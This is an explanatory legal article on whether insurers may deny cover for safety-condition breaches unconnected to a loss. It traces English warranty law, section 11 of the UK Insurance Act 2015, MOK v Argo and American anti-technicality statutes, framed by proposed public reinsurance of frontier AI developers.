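# Requiring a causal link between a safety breach and a loss before insurance cover is denied, and what the rule would mean for public reinsurance of frontier AI

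## How breaking a safety condition can cost a policyholder its cover

Under a causal-link rule, an insurer cannot refuse a claim over a breach of a policy condition if the breach had no connection with the loss. English law had no such general rule from the eighteenth century until 2016. A merchant who promised a crew of fifty and sailed with forty-six could lose all cover for the ship, whatever later happened to it. Section 11 of the United Kingdom's Insurance Act 2015 changed this by excusing some breaches that are irrelevant to the loss. Several American states have statutes with a similar aim but different tests.

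Proposals for governments to back insurance for frontier AI, the most capable AI models of the day, raise this issue in a new setting. An insurer would want safety conditions in an AI developer's policy, and the developer might break one and then face claims for a catastrophe that had some other cause. No public reinsurance of AI losses exists as of December 2026, so whoever designs the first scheme can decide whether the developer would keep its cover.

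### What an insurer promises, and who stands behind it

An insurer promises to compensate the policyholder for certain losses in return for a payment called the premium. The *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, which put the English law on insuring ships and cargoes into a single statute, describes this as a promise to indemnify the policyholder "in manner and to the extent thereby agreed". So the policyholder has only as much protection as the terms of the policy allow.

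Property insurance covers harm to the policyholder's own buildings, ships or goods, while liability insurance covers what the policyholder owes to other people. If an insurer refuses liability cover and the policyholder has no money left, the loss falls on the person the policyholder harmed. *Lonham v Scotbeef*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes a dispute over liability cover. The meat company Scotbeef had a claim against a warehouse business that went into liquidation in 2021. Scotbeef's hope of payment then depended on whether the warehouse's policy with its insurer, Lonham, still covered the debt.

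The insurer that deals with the policyholder is the direct insurer. It can buy insurance from a reinsurer, which agrees to bear part of its losses. In public reinsurance, a government agrees to bear losses above a set level, usually by paying the direct insurers. Suppose a company is fully insured for the £500 million it owes its victims. The direct insurer might bear the first £50 million, a private reinsurer the next £250 million, and a government the remaining £200 million.

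Insurance and reinsurance are separate contracts. Under the 1906 Act, the original policyholder has no right in the reinsurance unless the policy provides otherwise, so it collects from the direct insurer, which in turn collects from its reinsurers. If the direct insurer lawfully refuses the claim, it has no payment to recover from them. If only the reinsurer may refuse, the direct insurer must still pay the policyholder and bear the whole loss itself.

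### Three kinds of term and four consequences

A safety condition is a policy term that requires the policyholder to do or avoid something to make losses less likely or smaller, such as keeping the sprinklers working, employing a night watchman or staying out of a war zone. Insurers have written these requirements in several legal forms, and in the past the penalty for a breach depended on the form.

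The harshest form of safety condition was the warranty. In ordinary contract law, a warranty is a minor promise, and breaking it leads only to damages. In insurance, it is a policyholder's promise that something is or will be true, and the promise must hold exactly. A term can be a warranty without using the word. *Insurance Contract Law Issues Paper 2 Warranties* (2006), by staff of the English and Scottish Law Commissions, cites a film-finance policy under which the policyholder was to make six films. The court treated that undertaking as a warranty because it was fundamental to the deal and bore directly on the risk.

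A condition precedent is a term that the policyholder must meet before the insurer has to pay. *Risk definition in insurance law* (Gürses, 2018) distinguishes three kinds by what happens when the policyholder fails to meet them. With the first, the contract never comes into existence. With the second, the contract is valid but cover does not start. With the third, called a condition precedent to liability, the policyholder loses only the claim that the failure affects.

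An exclusion removes a kind of loss, or a set of circumstances, from the cover. Policies have not always labelled exclusions as such. Merkin, in *Implied marine warranties and the Insurance Act 2015*, notes that Lloyd's policies "warranted" corn and fish "free from average", meaning that the insurers would not pay for most partial losses of those goods. This was in substance an exclusion, as the policyholder promised nothing.

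The possible consequences of a breach also need to be distinguished. For example, a factory owner buys cover for a calendar year and warrants that the sprinklers will work throughout. The sprinklers fail on 1 March and work again from 1 June. Fires damage the factory in February, April and July.

- If the insurer may void the policy, it treats the whole contract as without effect and owes nothing for any of the fires. The 1906 Act gave insurers this remedy chiefly for untrue or incomplete information before the contract was made.
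- If the breach discharges the insurer, the February fire remains payable, but the insurer is free of every later loss, including the one in July. This was the old rule for warranties.
- If the breach suspends cover, the insurer pays for February and July and owes nothing for April.
- If the insurer may only deny a claim, it refuses that one payment and the rest of the cover continues. A late report of the April fire, where prompt notice was a condition precedent to liability, might have this result.

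It is imprecise to say, as writers often do, that a breach of warranty "voided" the policy, but the imprecision made little practical difference to a policyholder whose loss came after the breach.

### Strict compliance

The older English rule, strict compliance, took shape in disputes about ships. In *Jefferies v Legandra* (1691), the policyholder had promised that a ship would sail in convoy, but it lost the other vessels in bad weather and a French warship captured it. The court found no breach, because the separation was not the policyholder's fault. *The origin and history of warranties*, a chapter in a practitioners' book on warranties, points out that the court left open the causal question of whether a deliberate departure would have ended cover for every danger or only for the dangers that a convoy reduces.

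By the end of the eighteenth century, English insurers could refuse to pay for a breach of warranty that had been put right before the loss. In *De Hahn v Hartley* (1786) the policyholder warranted that a ship had sailed from Liverpool with 50 hands. It had left with 46, but took on six more at Anglesey, a short way along the coast, and had 52 aboard when an enemy captured it. The insurer owed nothing. *Retreat of Continuing Warranties?* (1997) quotes the reason given by the judge, Lord Mansfield: "It is perfectly immaterial for what purpose a warranty is introduced". In *Rich v Parker* (1798) the insurers also owed nothing, although the ship, which had sailed without the papers to prove it was American, obtained them before it was seized.

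A clear example of the rule is *Walter Monteath v David Crosse and Others*, which Scotland's Court of Session decided in 1788. Monteath had insured goods aboard the *Anna* under a warranty that she would sail from Jamaica with convoy. The fleet left on 25 July 1782 on a freak daytime breeze, but a sudden calm stopped the *Anna* as she tried to follow, and she caught up four days later. She sailed under the convoy's protection until a storm scattered it on 16 September, and the enemy captured her after that. Monteath argued that the four days "could have no possible influence on the situation of the ship" at the time of capture. The insurers replied that it did not matter whether the delay had affected the outcome, and the court found for them. Monteath's argument is close to what a policyholder must prove today under section 11.

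The rule was this severe for practical reasons. An underwriter in London could not see how many men were aboard a ship off Africa, and news of a loss came late and incomplete. The same practitioners' chapter traces strict liability to these poor communications and the resulting inability to prove what had caused a loss. A court could, however, find out whether a ship had left port with fifty men. Warranties also spared insurers from having to prove that a statement was material, meaning that it would have influenced a prudent insurer. A false statement in the negotiations counted only if it met this test, and Merkin records that judges regularly urged underwriters to use warranties if they wanted to avoid it.

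Another reason insurers wanted promises about the future was that English law let a policyholder increase the danger after the contract began, unless the policy forbade it. Soyer, in *Insuring cargoes in the new era*, quotes a nineteenth-century judge's remark that a person with fire insurance may light as many candles as he pleases, although each one adds to the danger. Insurers used warranties to limit such increases in risk. Lord Mansfield also saw strict enforcement of warranties as respect for the bargain. He reasoned that an underwriter who asked for a convoy would not have insured the ship without one, so the policyholder could not substitute an equivalent precaution.

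Parliament wrote the rule into section 33(3) of the Marine Insurance Act 1906. A warranty was a condition that the policyholder had to comply with exactly, "whether it be material to the risk or not". Unless the policy expressly said otherwise, a breach discharged the insurer from liability as of the date of the breach. Under section 34(2), the policyholder could not rely on having remedied the breach before the loss. Judges developed the law for other kinds of insurance in parallel.

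The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, clarified how the discharge worked only in 1991, in *Bank of Nova Scotia v Hellenic Mutual War Risks Association (Bermuda) Ltd*, known as *The Good Luck* after the ship. A bank had lent money against the ship, and the insurer, a mutual club of shipowners, had promised to tell the bank promptly if it "ceased to insure" the vessel. The owners sent the ship into a part of the Arabian Gulf that the insurance put off limits, and Iraqi missiles wrecked it. The club discovered the breach but did not tell the bank, which lent the owners more because it believed the insurance would pay. Lord Goff held that cover had stopped automatically at the moment of breach, without any decision by the insurer, though the insurer could choose to waive the breach afterwards. The contract itself survived, and the owners might still owe premium. The automatic rule hurt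 the insurer in this case because it meant the club had broken its promise to the bank.

A joint 2014 report by the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart discusses *Sugar Hut v Great Lakes*, where one policy covered four nightclubs and contained a warranty about kitchen flues. At one club the flues touched combustible material, and a fire broke out there, but the flues did not start it. The judge accepted that a breach of a true warranty at one club affected the cover for all four. Insurers could also add a declaration to the application form that the answers were the "basis of the contract", which turned every answer into a warranty, so one trivial mistake could end the cover.

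Courts sometimes avoided this result. In *Printpak v AGF*, an insurer refused a fire claim because the policyholder had broken a burglar-alarm warranty. The court read the policy as separate sections covering separate risks, so the breach did not defeat the fire claim. Policyholders could not count on such a reading. The Law Commissions accepted that insurers very rarely relied on a purely technical breach in court. *Background to the Insurance Act* explains that they were also concerned that the threat of this defence could lower settlements negotiated before a case reached court.

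### Suspension in place of discharge

Section 10 of the *Insurance Act 2015*, in force since August 2016, abolished the rule that a breach of warranty ends the insurer's liability under the contract. The insurer is now not liable for a loss that occurs between the breach and its remedy, or for a later loss attributable to something that happened in that interval. For example, if a ship strikes a reef while in breach and sinks after the breach has been remedied, the insurer need not pay. Other losses after the remedy are covered again.

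A policyholder usually remedies a breach by ceasing to be in breach. A missed deadline cannot be met afterwards, so the Act counts that breach as remedied once the risk becomes "essentially the same" as the one the parties originally contemplated. A premium due on 1 June and paid on the 15th therefore no longer defeats a claim for a storm in July. Some breaches cannot be remedied. Soyer gives the example of a cargo policy that requires the manufacturer to pack the container. Once someone else has packed it and the goods are on their way, the policyholder has no practical way to comply.

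Policyholders must still comply exactly with a warranty, but the consequences of a breach have changed. Monteath would probably recover today, since the *Anna* had been back under convoy protection for seven weeks before the storm. The outcome in *De Hahn* is less certain, because the promise there concerned the crew at Liverpool, before the insured voyage from Africa began. Soyer argues that when a warranty relates to the time before cover starts, a breach may prevent the insurer from ever coming on risk, and he does not expect the 2015 Act to change that.

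The Court of Appeal applied the section in March 2025, in a case between the insurer Lonham and Scotbeef. The warehouse's policy made it a condition precedent that the business "continuously trades under the conditions declared and approved by underwriters". The warehouse had failed to make its standard trade terms part of its contract with Scotbeef. According to the law firm Deneys, in *Representations, warranties and the UK Insurance Act 2015*, the court classed the clause as a warranty and applied section 10. Lonham won its appeal. The lapse was relevant because those trade terms would have limited what the warehouse owed. According to another firm, Mishcon de Reya, Lord Justice Fraser remarked that there is still little case law on how the Act operates.

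Under section 10, cover depends entirely on whether the policyholder is in breach when the loss happens. Gürses gives the example of a yacht whose owner warrants a full crew at all times. The master leaves, and the owner takes two months to find another. If fire damages the yacht after the new master arrives, cover has resumed and the owner is insured. If the fire happens during those two months, the owner is not covered, even if no master could have prevented it. For a loss during the breach, suspending cover has the same effect as discharging the insurer.

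For example, a shopkeeper's policy requires a particular lock on the back window, but she never fits it. A river flood later ruins her stock, and the window plays no part in the damage. If the lock requirement is a warranty, section 10 by itself lets the insurer refuse the claim because she was in breach when the flood happened. A causal-link rule would stop the insurer from refusing on that ground, because the lock could not have kept the water out.

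## Section 11 of the UK Insurance Act 2015, step by step

Section 11 of the *Insurance Act 2015* gives the shopkeeper with the missing window lock a way to challenge her insurer's refusal to pay. An insurer may not use a breach to refuse or reduce a claim if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred, in the circumstances in which it occurred. This test has applied to new insurance contracts throughout the United Kingdom since August 2016.

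Sections 10 and 11 overlap only where the term is a warranty. Section 10 suspends cover while the policyholder is in breach, and section 11 makes an exception for losses that the breach could not have made more likely. For other terms, such as exclusions, the policyholder can rely only on section 11.

A court would first ask whether the policyholder broke a term, then whether complying with that term would tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, and finally whether the policyholder has shown that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred.

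### What the term tends to prevent

The insurer begins the dispute by pointing to a breach, and the court has to decide what the term required and whether the policyholder complied. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, whose 2014 joint report (Law Com No 353) led to section 11, expected the policyholder to raise the new rule at this point, as a counter-argument.

Section 11 covers a term only if complying with it "would tend to reduce" the risk of a certain kind of loss, loss in a certain place, or loss during a certain period. A burglar-alarm requirement, for example, concerns a kind of loss. To illustrate location, the Commissions returned to *Sugar Hut*, where faulty kitchen flues at one nightclub affected the cover for all four. They thought a court could treat the flue warranty as a separate promise for each club, so that a breach at one would not defeat a claim at another,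 but they did not know whether courts would be willing to do so.

The Commissions illustrated the point about time with a Canadian case, *The Bamcell II*. The owners of a converted barge had warranted that they would employ a night watchman, and fire damaged the barge in the middle of the afternoon. The Supreme Court of Canada found for the owners by deciding that the promise was not a warranty, which the Commissions found hard to reconcile with its clear wording. Under a rule about the time of the loss, a court could accept that the promise was a warranty and still make the insurer pay.

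The court looks at what complying with the term would usually achieve, regardless of what the insurer intended. The Commissions first proposed asking what a term was "designed" to do. Respondents pointed out that many insurers use standard forms, and that a court was unlikely to hear from the person who drafted them. The Commissions therefore chose the more objective phrase "tend to reduce", influenced by similar wording in New York's insurance code.

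Section 11 does not apply to a deadline for paying the premium, because the deadline has no effect on the chance of a loss. It also doesn't apply to a term that defines the risk as a whole, such as a ban on commercial use.

### What the policyholder has to show

The policyholder bears the burden of proof, which is easy to meet when the loss is of a quite different kind from the one the term guards against. The government's Explanatory Notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, which are a guide and not part of the law, give an example much like the shopkeeper's, with a missing window lock and a flood. According to the notes, the policyholder should succeed.

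The burden is much heavier when the loss is of the kind the term was meant to prevent. Suppose a warehouse owner promises to employ a night watchman and does not. Lightning starts a fire at two in the morning, and the fire brigade's report concludes that the building would probably have burned down anyway. A watchman might have raised the alarm while the fire was small. The owner can show that the breach probably made no difference, but section 11 requires proof that it could not have increased the risk, so the claim would probably fail. If the lightning had struck at noon, when the term did not require a watchman, the owner would win.

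Section 11 is all or nothing, with no provision for paying part of a claim because the breach had a small effect. It also removes only the defence based on the irrelevant breach, so the insurer keeps any others. In an example from the Commissions' report, a yacht owner fits the wrong padlock and also takes paying customers on fishing trips, despite a warranty that the yacht is for pleasure use only. A storm damages the yacht during one of these trips. The insurer can refuse the claim because of the commercial use, but not because of the padlock.

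### Why the notes say that no causal link is needed

Lawyers sometimes say that the reform requires causation. In July 2014 the law firm Mills & Reeve told its clients that the Law Commissions had proposed to make insurers prove "a causal relationship" between the breach and the policyholder's loss. That description fits neither the proposal nor the Act. The insurer does not have to prove what effect the breach had, and the policyholder cannot win merely by showing that the breach did not cause the loss.

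Paragraph 96 of the Explanatory Notes states that a "direct causal link between the breach and the ultimate loss is not required". Paragraph 92 gives the aim as allowing an insurer to rely on a breach only if it "could potentially have had some bearing on the risk" of the actual loss. Together, they mean that a breach can defeat a claim even if it did not contribute to the loss, as long as it might have done so, and the rule therefore protects policyholders less than its popular description suggests.

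The Law Commissions illustrated this for the House of Lords with two road accidents. A car's owner has warranted that it will be roadworthy, but one headlight is defective. In the first accident, the car skids on black ice in the dark. The headlight did not cause the skid, but it could have contributed, so the insurer does not have to pay. In the second, the car hits a truck in broad daylight, when headlights are not needed, so the insurer must pay. The Commissions added that neither side would have to prove what had actually caused the accident.

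Meixian Song, in *Causation or correlation* (2023), quotes these examples and doubts that they are consistent. Darkness and daylight are facts about the particular accident. If the court may consider them, the driver could also try to argue that the ice would have been invisible even with a working headlight, which is an argument about cause. Merkin and Gürses made a similar objection in 2016. They thought that the words "in the circumstances in which it occurred" require a court to ask why the loss happened, and that the Commissions might have achieved their aim if Parliament had left those words out. The test therefore depends on how many details count as circumstances. If only broad facts count, such as the time of day, the policyholder's burden stays heavy. If every known detail counts, the test becomes close to a test of causation.

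Song proposes reading section 11 as a test of general causation, meaning a causal link between types of event. For example, we can say that smoking causes lung cancer without claiming that it caused a particular person's illness. Insurers often set prices by correlation alone. Buildings without burglar alarms may burn more often, for instance, because cautious people are more likely both to install alarms and to avoid fires. If correlation were enough, an insurer could refuse a fire claim because a burglar alarm was missing. On Song's reading it could not, unless the missing alarm was the sort of thing that could help cause the fire, as it might be if a burglar started it.

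### How the clause changed on its way through Parliament

The idea is older than the 2014 report. According to a chapter on i-law, a legal database, the English Law Commission made proposals in 1980 that would have let a policyholder recover after breaching a warranty if the warranty guarded against a different type of loss. The policyholder could also have recovered for the same type of loss if the breach "could not have increased the risk" that the loss would happen in the way it did. The proposals excluded marine, aviation and transport insurance.

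In 2007 the English and Scottish Commissions considered a causal test instead. According to Song, they gave it up because it would have made warranties about facts such as past claims or an employee's criminal record almost useless. These facts do not cause later claims or thefts, but they matter greatly to an insurer deciding whether to offer cover.

By 2014 the Commissions had settled on a narrower target, which their report describes as insurers' reliance on "blatantly irrelevant warranties" to escape liability for an unconnected loss. Clause 11 of the Scottish Law Commission's draft *Insurance Contracts Bill* (June 2014) was headed "Terms relevant to particular descriptions of loss". It compared only the type of loss the term addressed with the type that had occurred. The report gives the example of a missing door lock. If burglars came in through a window, the insurer would still owe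 nothing, because the lock requirement concerned break-ins and a break-in had occurred.

The government left clause 11 out of the Bill it introduced in July 2014. The Bill was using a fast procedure for uncontroversial Law Commission bills, and Lord Newby, the minister in the Lords, later explained that the clause was too controversial for that procedure. According to *Insurance Bill update*, a note from the time by the law firm Michelmores, critics feared that the clause would create uncertainty and might apply to terms that define the risk as a whole. Lord Newby admitted that it was hard to argue against the policy itself.

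The Law Commission then wrote a new version that expressly excluded terms defining the risk as a whole. It also required the policyholder to show that "its breach of the term" could not have increased the risk of the actual loss in the actual circumstances. The new test resembled the second part of the 1980 proposal. Lord Woolf, a former senior judge, put the text forward in the special committee examining the Bill. The UK Parliament's *Special Public Bill Committee* page dates the committee's report to 24 December 2014.

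On 8 January 2015 Lord Newby moved the clause as a government amendment, describing it as Lord Woolf's text "with a few slight amendments" (Parallel Parliament, 2015). One of these replaced "its breach of the term" with "the non-compliance with the term". Nobody in that debate discussed the change. The House of Commons accepted the clause without opposition on 3 February, according to Parallel Parliament's *Insurance Bill [Lords] Debate* (2015).

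Section 11 does not specify whether the insurer must pay if the burglars came in through the window. The Commissions' answer was based on a draft that ignored the circumstances of the loss. Under the enacted wording, a policyholder who can prove that the burglars never went near the door can reasonably argue that the missing lock could not have increased the risk of this break-in. If nobody knows whether the burglars tried the door first, the policyholder will probably lose.

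### The missing certificate in MOK v Argo

The first English judgment to discuss section 11 was *MOK v Argo*, which Mrs Justice Dias (2024) decided in July 2024, nearly eight years after the Act took effect. MOK Petro Energy, an oil trader based in Dubai, had insured a cargo of petrol blended with methanol for $7.5 million for a voyage from Oman to Yemen in May 2017. Methanol absorbs water, and a blend that takes in too much separates into layers unless it stays warm. The Yemeni authorities found that the cargo was separating and refused to let it in, and MOK eventually sold it as salvage. MOK claimed directly against the reinsurers, as a clause in the policy allowed.

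About nine tonnes of water had entered the cargo during loading, and both sides accepted that this was accidental. MOK argued that the water had ruined a sound cargo. The judge found that the blend would have separated at about 17°C even without the water, and that the water raised this temperature to 29°C. The cargo was unmarketable and worth the same with or without the water, so MOK had suffered no insured loss and its claim failed.

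The judge also considered the reinsurers' other defence, because the parties had spent much time on it at the trial. The policy contained a warranty that a recognised marine surveyor would carry out a survey at the loading port, including "inspection/certification" of the cleanliness of the ship's tanks and of the pipelines connecting the ship to the tanks on shore. The surveyors had inspected and certified the ship's tanks. They had also checked the pipelines by opening the drain valves at the lowest point, tapping the pipes to hear whether they sounded hollow and asking the terminal about earlier cargoes. The judge accepted that these checks were enough.

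However, nobody certified the pipelines until March 2023, almost six years later and well after legal proceedings began. The judge held that the warranty required both an inspection and a certificate issued within a reasonable time afterwards. MOK was therefore in breach, even though the judge described the inspection as the critical part and thought the certificate useful only as evidence. She said insurers could rely on a breach "no matter how technical the argument might be".

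She then turned to sections 10 and 11. Nobody had given evidence of what a reasonable time for the certificate would have been, so she could not tell whether the loss had come before or after the breach. The reinsurers would have been liable if the loss came first, but otherwise MOK had to rely on section 11. Its lawyers argued that the only breach was the lack of a certificate, which could not have let water into the cargo.

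The judge disagreed. She held that a court applying section 11 must consider the term as a whole, not the particular way the policyholder broke it. Compliance with the whole warranty, including the inspection, could have reduced the risk of water contamination, so she concluded that non-compliance could have increased it and that section 11 would not have saved the claim. She cited paragraph 96 of the Explanatory Notes in support.

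These remarks were not necessary for the decision because MOK had already lost. They are therefore *obiter*, which means later courts may consider them but do not have to follow them.

### Did the judge test the right breach?

The law firm HFW, which acted for MOK, makes a practical objection in *Court gives pause for thought on issues of damage*. A policyholder may do almost everything a term requires, fail in some minor way that has no bearing on the loss, and still be unable to use section 11. The outcome would then depend on how the insurer arranged its wording. If the policy had put inspection and certification in separate clauses, the missing certificate would have breached a clause about paperwork. HFW concludes that policyholders should ask for warranties to be split into as many separate clauses as possible.

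Another law firm, HSF Kramer, points out that the judgment does not quote paragraph 92 of the notes, which refers to "some bearing" on the actual loss. The missing certificate had no obvious bearing on the loss. Peck, a solicitor at a firm that represents policyholders, calls the decision harsh and expects policyholders to argue that it depended on the particular wording and facts of the case.

The judge's use of paragraph 96 is also open to question. That paragraph explains what sort of connection between breach and loss is enough, but not what counts as the breach. A court could ask whether the missing certificate alone might have increased the risk of water contamination without applying a test of causation. The judgment also does not consider whether the completed inspection was one of the "circumstances" of the loss. If it was, the warranty's protection against contamination had largely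 been obtained. MOK could have added that the water probably came largely from the ship's tanks, a point the reinsurers did not seriously dispute, and that the surveyors had certified those tanks.

Song's analysis predates the judgment but raises a further difficulty for it. Missing certificates may well be correlated with careless loading, and an insurer could reasonably charge more to a trader who never obtains them. On Song's reading, that correlation would not be enough for the reinsurers unless the lack of a certificate could itself help water enter the cargo.

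The judge's reading can be well defended from the wording of the section. Subsection (1) concerns what compliance with the term would tend to do, subsections (2) and (3) refer to non-compliance with the term, and none of the three mentions a particular breach. The change from "its breach" to "the non-compliance" in January 2015 slightly supports this reading, although the judge did not refer to it and Lord Newby called the amendments slight. The Commissions' door lock example also supports it, because they accepted that an insurer could sometimes rely on a breach that was in fact irrelevant.

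If courts divide each safety condition into its smallest parts, insurers will also face more disputes about what happened. Parties ask for certificates to avoid such disputes. At the trial, seven years after the loading, the surveyor produced a notebook that recorded the petrol line as empty but did not mention the methanol line. The judge acknowledged that the surveyor might not have checked the methanol line, and needed to hear him give evidence before believing that he had. A prompt certificate would have made much of this unnecessary.

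But a certificate's value as evidence has little to do with the risk of water in the cargo, and section 11 is concerned with risk. The policyholder bears the burden of proof, so one that has no certificate and cannot prove the inspection another way will lose anyway. MOK proved that the inspection took place. The objection to the whole-term reading therefore seems stronger than the defence, at least where the policyholder has complied with the part of the term that protects against the loss.

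The court might still have been right to refuse the claim on narrower grounds, without treating the inspection as though it had never happened. The judge thought that MOK had almost certainly not instructed the surveyors to inspect the pipelines, and that they would have needed specific instructions to take samples. A surveyor who has to sign a certificate may also look more carefully. MOK would have had to show that a properly commissioned and certified inspection could not have reduced the risk, and nobody had established where all of the water came from.

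The court refused permission to appeal, and English courts do not appear to have ruled on section 11 since. The Court of Appeal decided the 2025 *Scotbeef* case under section 10, as Simmons & Simmons' *Scotbeef* explains. A Singapore judge discussed section 11 the same year in *OCBC v Argoglobal*, but those remarks were again *obiter* and do not bind English courts. A July 2026 ruling, which Hill Dickinson's *Breach of duty of fair presentation of risk leads to avoidance* (2026) summarises, concerned information a policyholder withheld before the contract. The whole-term reading therefore appears to be the only English judicial guidance on section 11, and it has little authority.

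### When businesses can agree to a stricter rule

A consumer policy cannot exclude the protection of section 11. In the Commissions' example, an insurer could not refuse a subsidence claim because of a faulty smoke alarm, whatever the policy's wording. For businesses, section 11 is only a default, so the parties may agree that breaking a certain condition ends cover for every kind of loss, even losses unrelated to the condition's purpose.

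Section 16 of the Act permits such a term if the insurer meets the transparency requirements in section 17. The insurer must take sufficient steps to draw the term to the policyholder's attention before they make the contract, and the term's effect must be clear and unambiguous. A policyholder that already knew of the term cannot rely on the insurer's failure to point it out. The Commissions advised insurers to state the consequences of a breach in the term itself.

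A peer warned in the Lords that insurers might use standard wording to defeat the reform. He asked whether the government would monitor the transparency requirements to prevent "relentless contracting out simply by way of forms" (Hansard's *Insurance Bill [HL]* (2014)).

The policy in *MOK v Argo* warned that failure to comply with a warranty would "in normal circumstances" void the policy, which might look like an attempt to contract out. Unusually, the policyholder, MOK, wanted it to count as one. MOK argued that a breach would then make the whole policy void, and that the reinsurers could no longer rely on this because they had defended the case on the basis that the policy was valid. The judge held that the sentence was only a warning. It did not explain what normal circumstances were, or what would happen in abnormal ones. She was unsure whether section 17 applies when the policyholder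 is the one relying on the term, but if it did, the sentence would have been too ambiguous to satisfy it.

An insurer that wants to contract out of section 11 needs to be much more explicit. A warehouse policy could provide that the insurer will not pay for any loss, including flood and theft, while the sprinklers are out of order, and that section 11 does not apply. If the insurer pointed this out before the contract was made, a business that accepted it could lose its flood cover because of a broken sprinkler.

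## American statutes that excuse breaches unrelated to the loss

US states write most American insurance law, and long before the UK did, some of them limited insurers' power to deny cover over breaches unrelated to the loss. Iowa's 1897 code had such a provision, and Nebraska and Texas followed in 1913. Lawyers often call these laws anti-technicality statutes.

American statutes that excuse breaches unrelated to the loss use two tests. Under the contributed-to-the-loss test, a breach gives the insurer a defence only if it helped cause the loss. Under the increased-the-risk test, the breach need only have made a loss more likely. Wisconsin lets the insurer rely on either test.

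A more common kind of statute treats a policyholder's statements as representations rather than warranties, so an untrue statement defeats a claim only if it was fraudulent or mattered to the insurer's decision. Gabel's *Warranties and Representations in Aviation Insurance* (1988) lists about thirty states with such statutes. Alabama's version, which Gabel quotes as typical, concerns statements made in an application or in negotiations. It does not help a policyholder who promises to keep a safeguard working during the policy and then fails to do so.

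### Did the breach contribute to the loss?

Texas legislators complained in 1913 that insurers' technical defences had made it almost impossible to collect on a personal property policy by suing. The modern version of their statute is section 862.054, among the *Fire Insurance* provisions of the Texas Insurance Code (2001). Under it, an insurer cannot use a breach as a defence unless the breach "contributed to cause the destruction of the property". The section applies only to fire insurance on personal property (movable things, not buildings), and it does not specify who must prove that the breach contributed.

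In *Texas Farm Bureau Mutual Insurance Co. v. Carnes* (1967), the Texas Court of Civil Appeals applied an earlier version of the statute to a cotton-picking machine. The policy limited the machine's hired work to within 50 miles of where its owner, Carnes, kept it, but it caught fire about 150 miles away. A jury found that the distance had not contributed to the fire, and the insurer had to pay. The jury had also found the limit material to the risk, but the court held that this was not a complete defence, because a fact can matter to an insurer's decision without contributing to a particular fire.

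The insurer's main argument was that the mileage limit fell outside the statute under an unusual Texas rule. *McPherson v Camden Fire* (1920) had confined the statute to terms whose breach might have contributed to a loss but did not. Texas courts have therefore let insurers enforce bans on additional insurance and requirements to keep business records in an iron safe, since breaching these could never start a fire. The court rejected the insurer's argument because extra work far from home could have contributed to a fire.

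As a result, a Texas policyholder may have less protection when the term it broke has nothing to do with fires. The judges in *McPherson* took this view because the title of the 1913 Act referred to "immaterial provisions", which suggested that the legislature did not mean to cover every term. A requirement to file safety reports might fall outside the Texas statute for the same reason.

The Texas statute was also at issue in the leading American case on marine warranties, *Wilburn Boat Co v Fireman's Fund Insurance Co*. Fire destroyed the *Wanderer*, a houseboat on Lake Texoma, on the Texas-Oklahoma border. Its owners had broken several policy terms, including a promise to use the boat only for private purposes. Federal courts decide marine insurance disputes under admiralty law, and the lower courts held that a federal rule of strict compliance defeated the claim. In 1955 the US Supreme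 Court found no established federal rule on the effect of such a breach, declined to create one, and left the question to state law.

In 1960, after the case went back to the trial court, the judge applied the Texas statute and found that carrying paying passengers had nothing to do with the fire. An appeal court approved this part of the decision in 1962 but reversed the judgment on other grounds. The same breach would probably defeat a claim in the UK, because section 11 does not apply to a term that limits a boat to private use.

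Nebraska's rule is much wider, because section 44-358 of the Nebraska Revised Statutes, *Policies; misrepresentations; warranties; conditions; effect* (2023), applies to "any contract or policy of insurance". An insurer can deny cover for a breach only if the breach "shall exist at the time of the loss and contribute to the loss". The section overrides any contrary policy term, so a Nebraska business, unlike a British one, cannot give up this protection by contract.

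Nebraska courts have used the section to excuse owners who mortgaged insured property without permission, because the mortgage did not cause the fire. They have also applied it to fidelity bonds, which protect employers against dishonest staff. According to Justia's summary of *Devese v. Transguard Ins. Co. of America* (2011), the state's Supreme Court applied the section to a driver's accident policy that did not cover losses occurring while the driver had no valid commercial licence. The court held that the section required proof of a causal link between the missing licence and the loss.

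In practice, Nebraska insurers bear the burden of showing that a breach contributed to the loss. In a fire insurance case, the Nebraska Supreme Court (1931) noted that nothing in the record showed that the breaches the insurer cited in its defence had contributed to the loss. The insurer had not claimed that they had.

However, a breach can contribute to a loss without having increased the risk of one. In *Johnson v Caledonian* (1933), an owner moved an insured horse to a place the policy did not cover, where lightning killed it. The court held that the move had contributed to the loss. The horse would have survived if it had stayed at home, but nobody could have known beforehand that the new place was more dangerous.

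Iowa's statute uses similar words but puts the burden of proof on the policyholder rather than the insurer. Under section 515.101 of the Iowa Code, *Conditions and stipulations invalidating policy* (2023), a policyholder can recover "if the plaintiff shows" that the breach "did not contribute to the loss". If nobody can discover how a fire started, a policyholder who has broken a safety condition will probably lose in Iowa but win in Nebraska.

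The Iowa section covers only insurance on real and personal property, and it has many exceptions. It does not protect a policyholder who leaves the premises vacant, takes out other insurance, removes the property or changes its use in a way that makes the risk more hazardous. An insurer can rely on any of these exceptions, whatever caused the loss.

### Did the breach increase the risk?

Under section 3106 of the New York Insurance Law, *Warranty defined; effect of breach* (2014), a warranty is a term that makes cover depend on a fact that "tends to diminish" the risk of a loss, or on the absence of a fact that tends to increase it, whatever the insurer calls the term. A breach defeats a claim only if it "materially increases the risk of loss, damage or injury within the coverage". Gabel credits the insurance scholar E. W. Patterson with developing the statute and considers it the best conceived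 of the risk-based statutes.

Under New York's statute, an insurer can deny cover for a breach of warranty that materially increased the risk, without showing that the breach caused the loss. An appeal court restated the need for a material increase in risk in 2006, in *Anjay Corp. v Those Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's of London*, published by New York Courts. In a later case, a building owner had promised to keep the premises locked and secured, but the building was open and squatters were living there when it burned. The insurer won by showing the breach and a material increase in risk, and did not have to prove that a squatter started the fire. The statute does not specify who bears the burden of proof, but in that case the insurer produced the evidence on both points.

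Section 3106 also provides that if a policy specifies two or more distinct kinds of loss, a breach defeats only claims for the kinds whose risk it materially increased. The shopkeeper who never fitted the window lock would therefore recover for her flood if her policy listed theft and flood separately. She would have more difficulty recovering if it covered all damage to her stock, because the missing lock increased the risk of damage in general.

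The second subsection of section 627.409 of the Florida Statutes, *Representations in applications; warranties* (2023), deals with broken warranties and conditions only in "wet marine" and transportation insurance. As defined in the same statutes, that category includes cover for ships, for goods in transit and for a shipowner's liability to others. An insurer can refuse a claim because of such a breach only if the breach "increased the hazard by any means within the control of the insured". Again, the text does not allocate the burden of proof.

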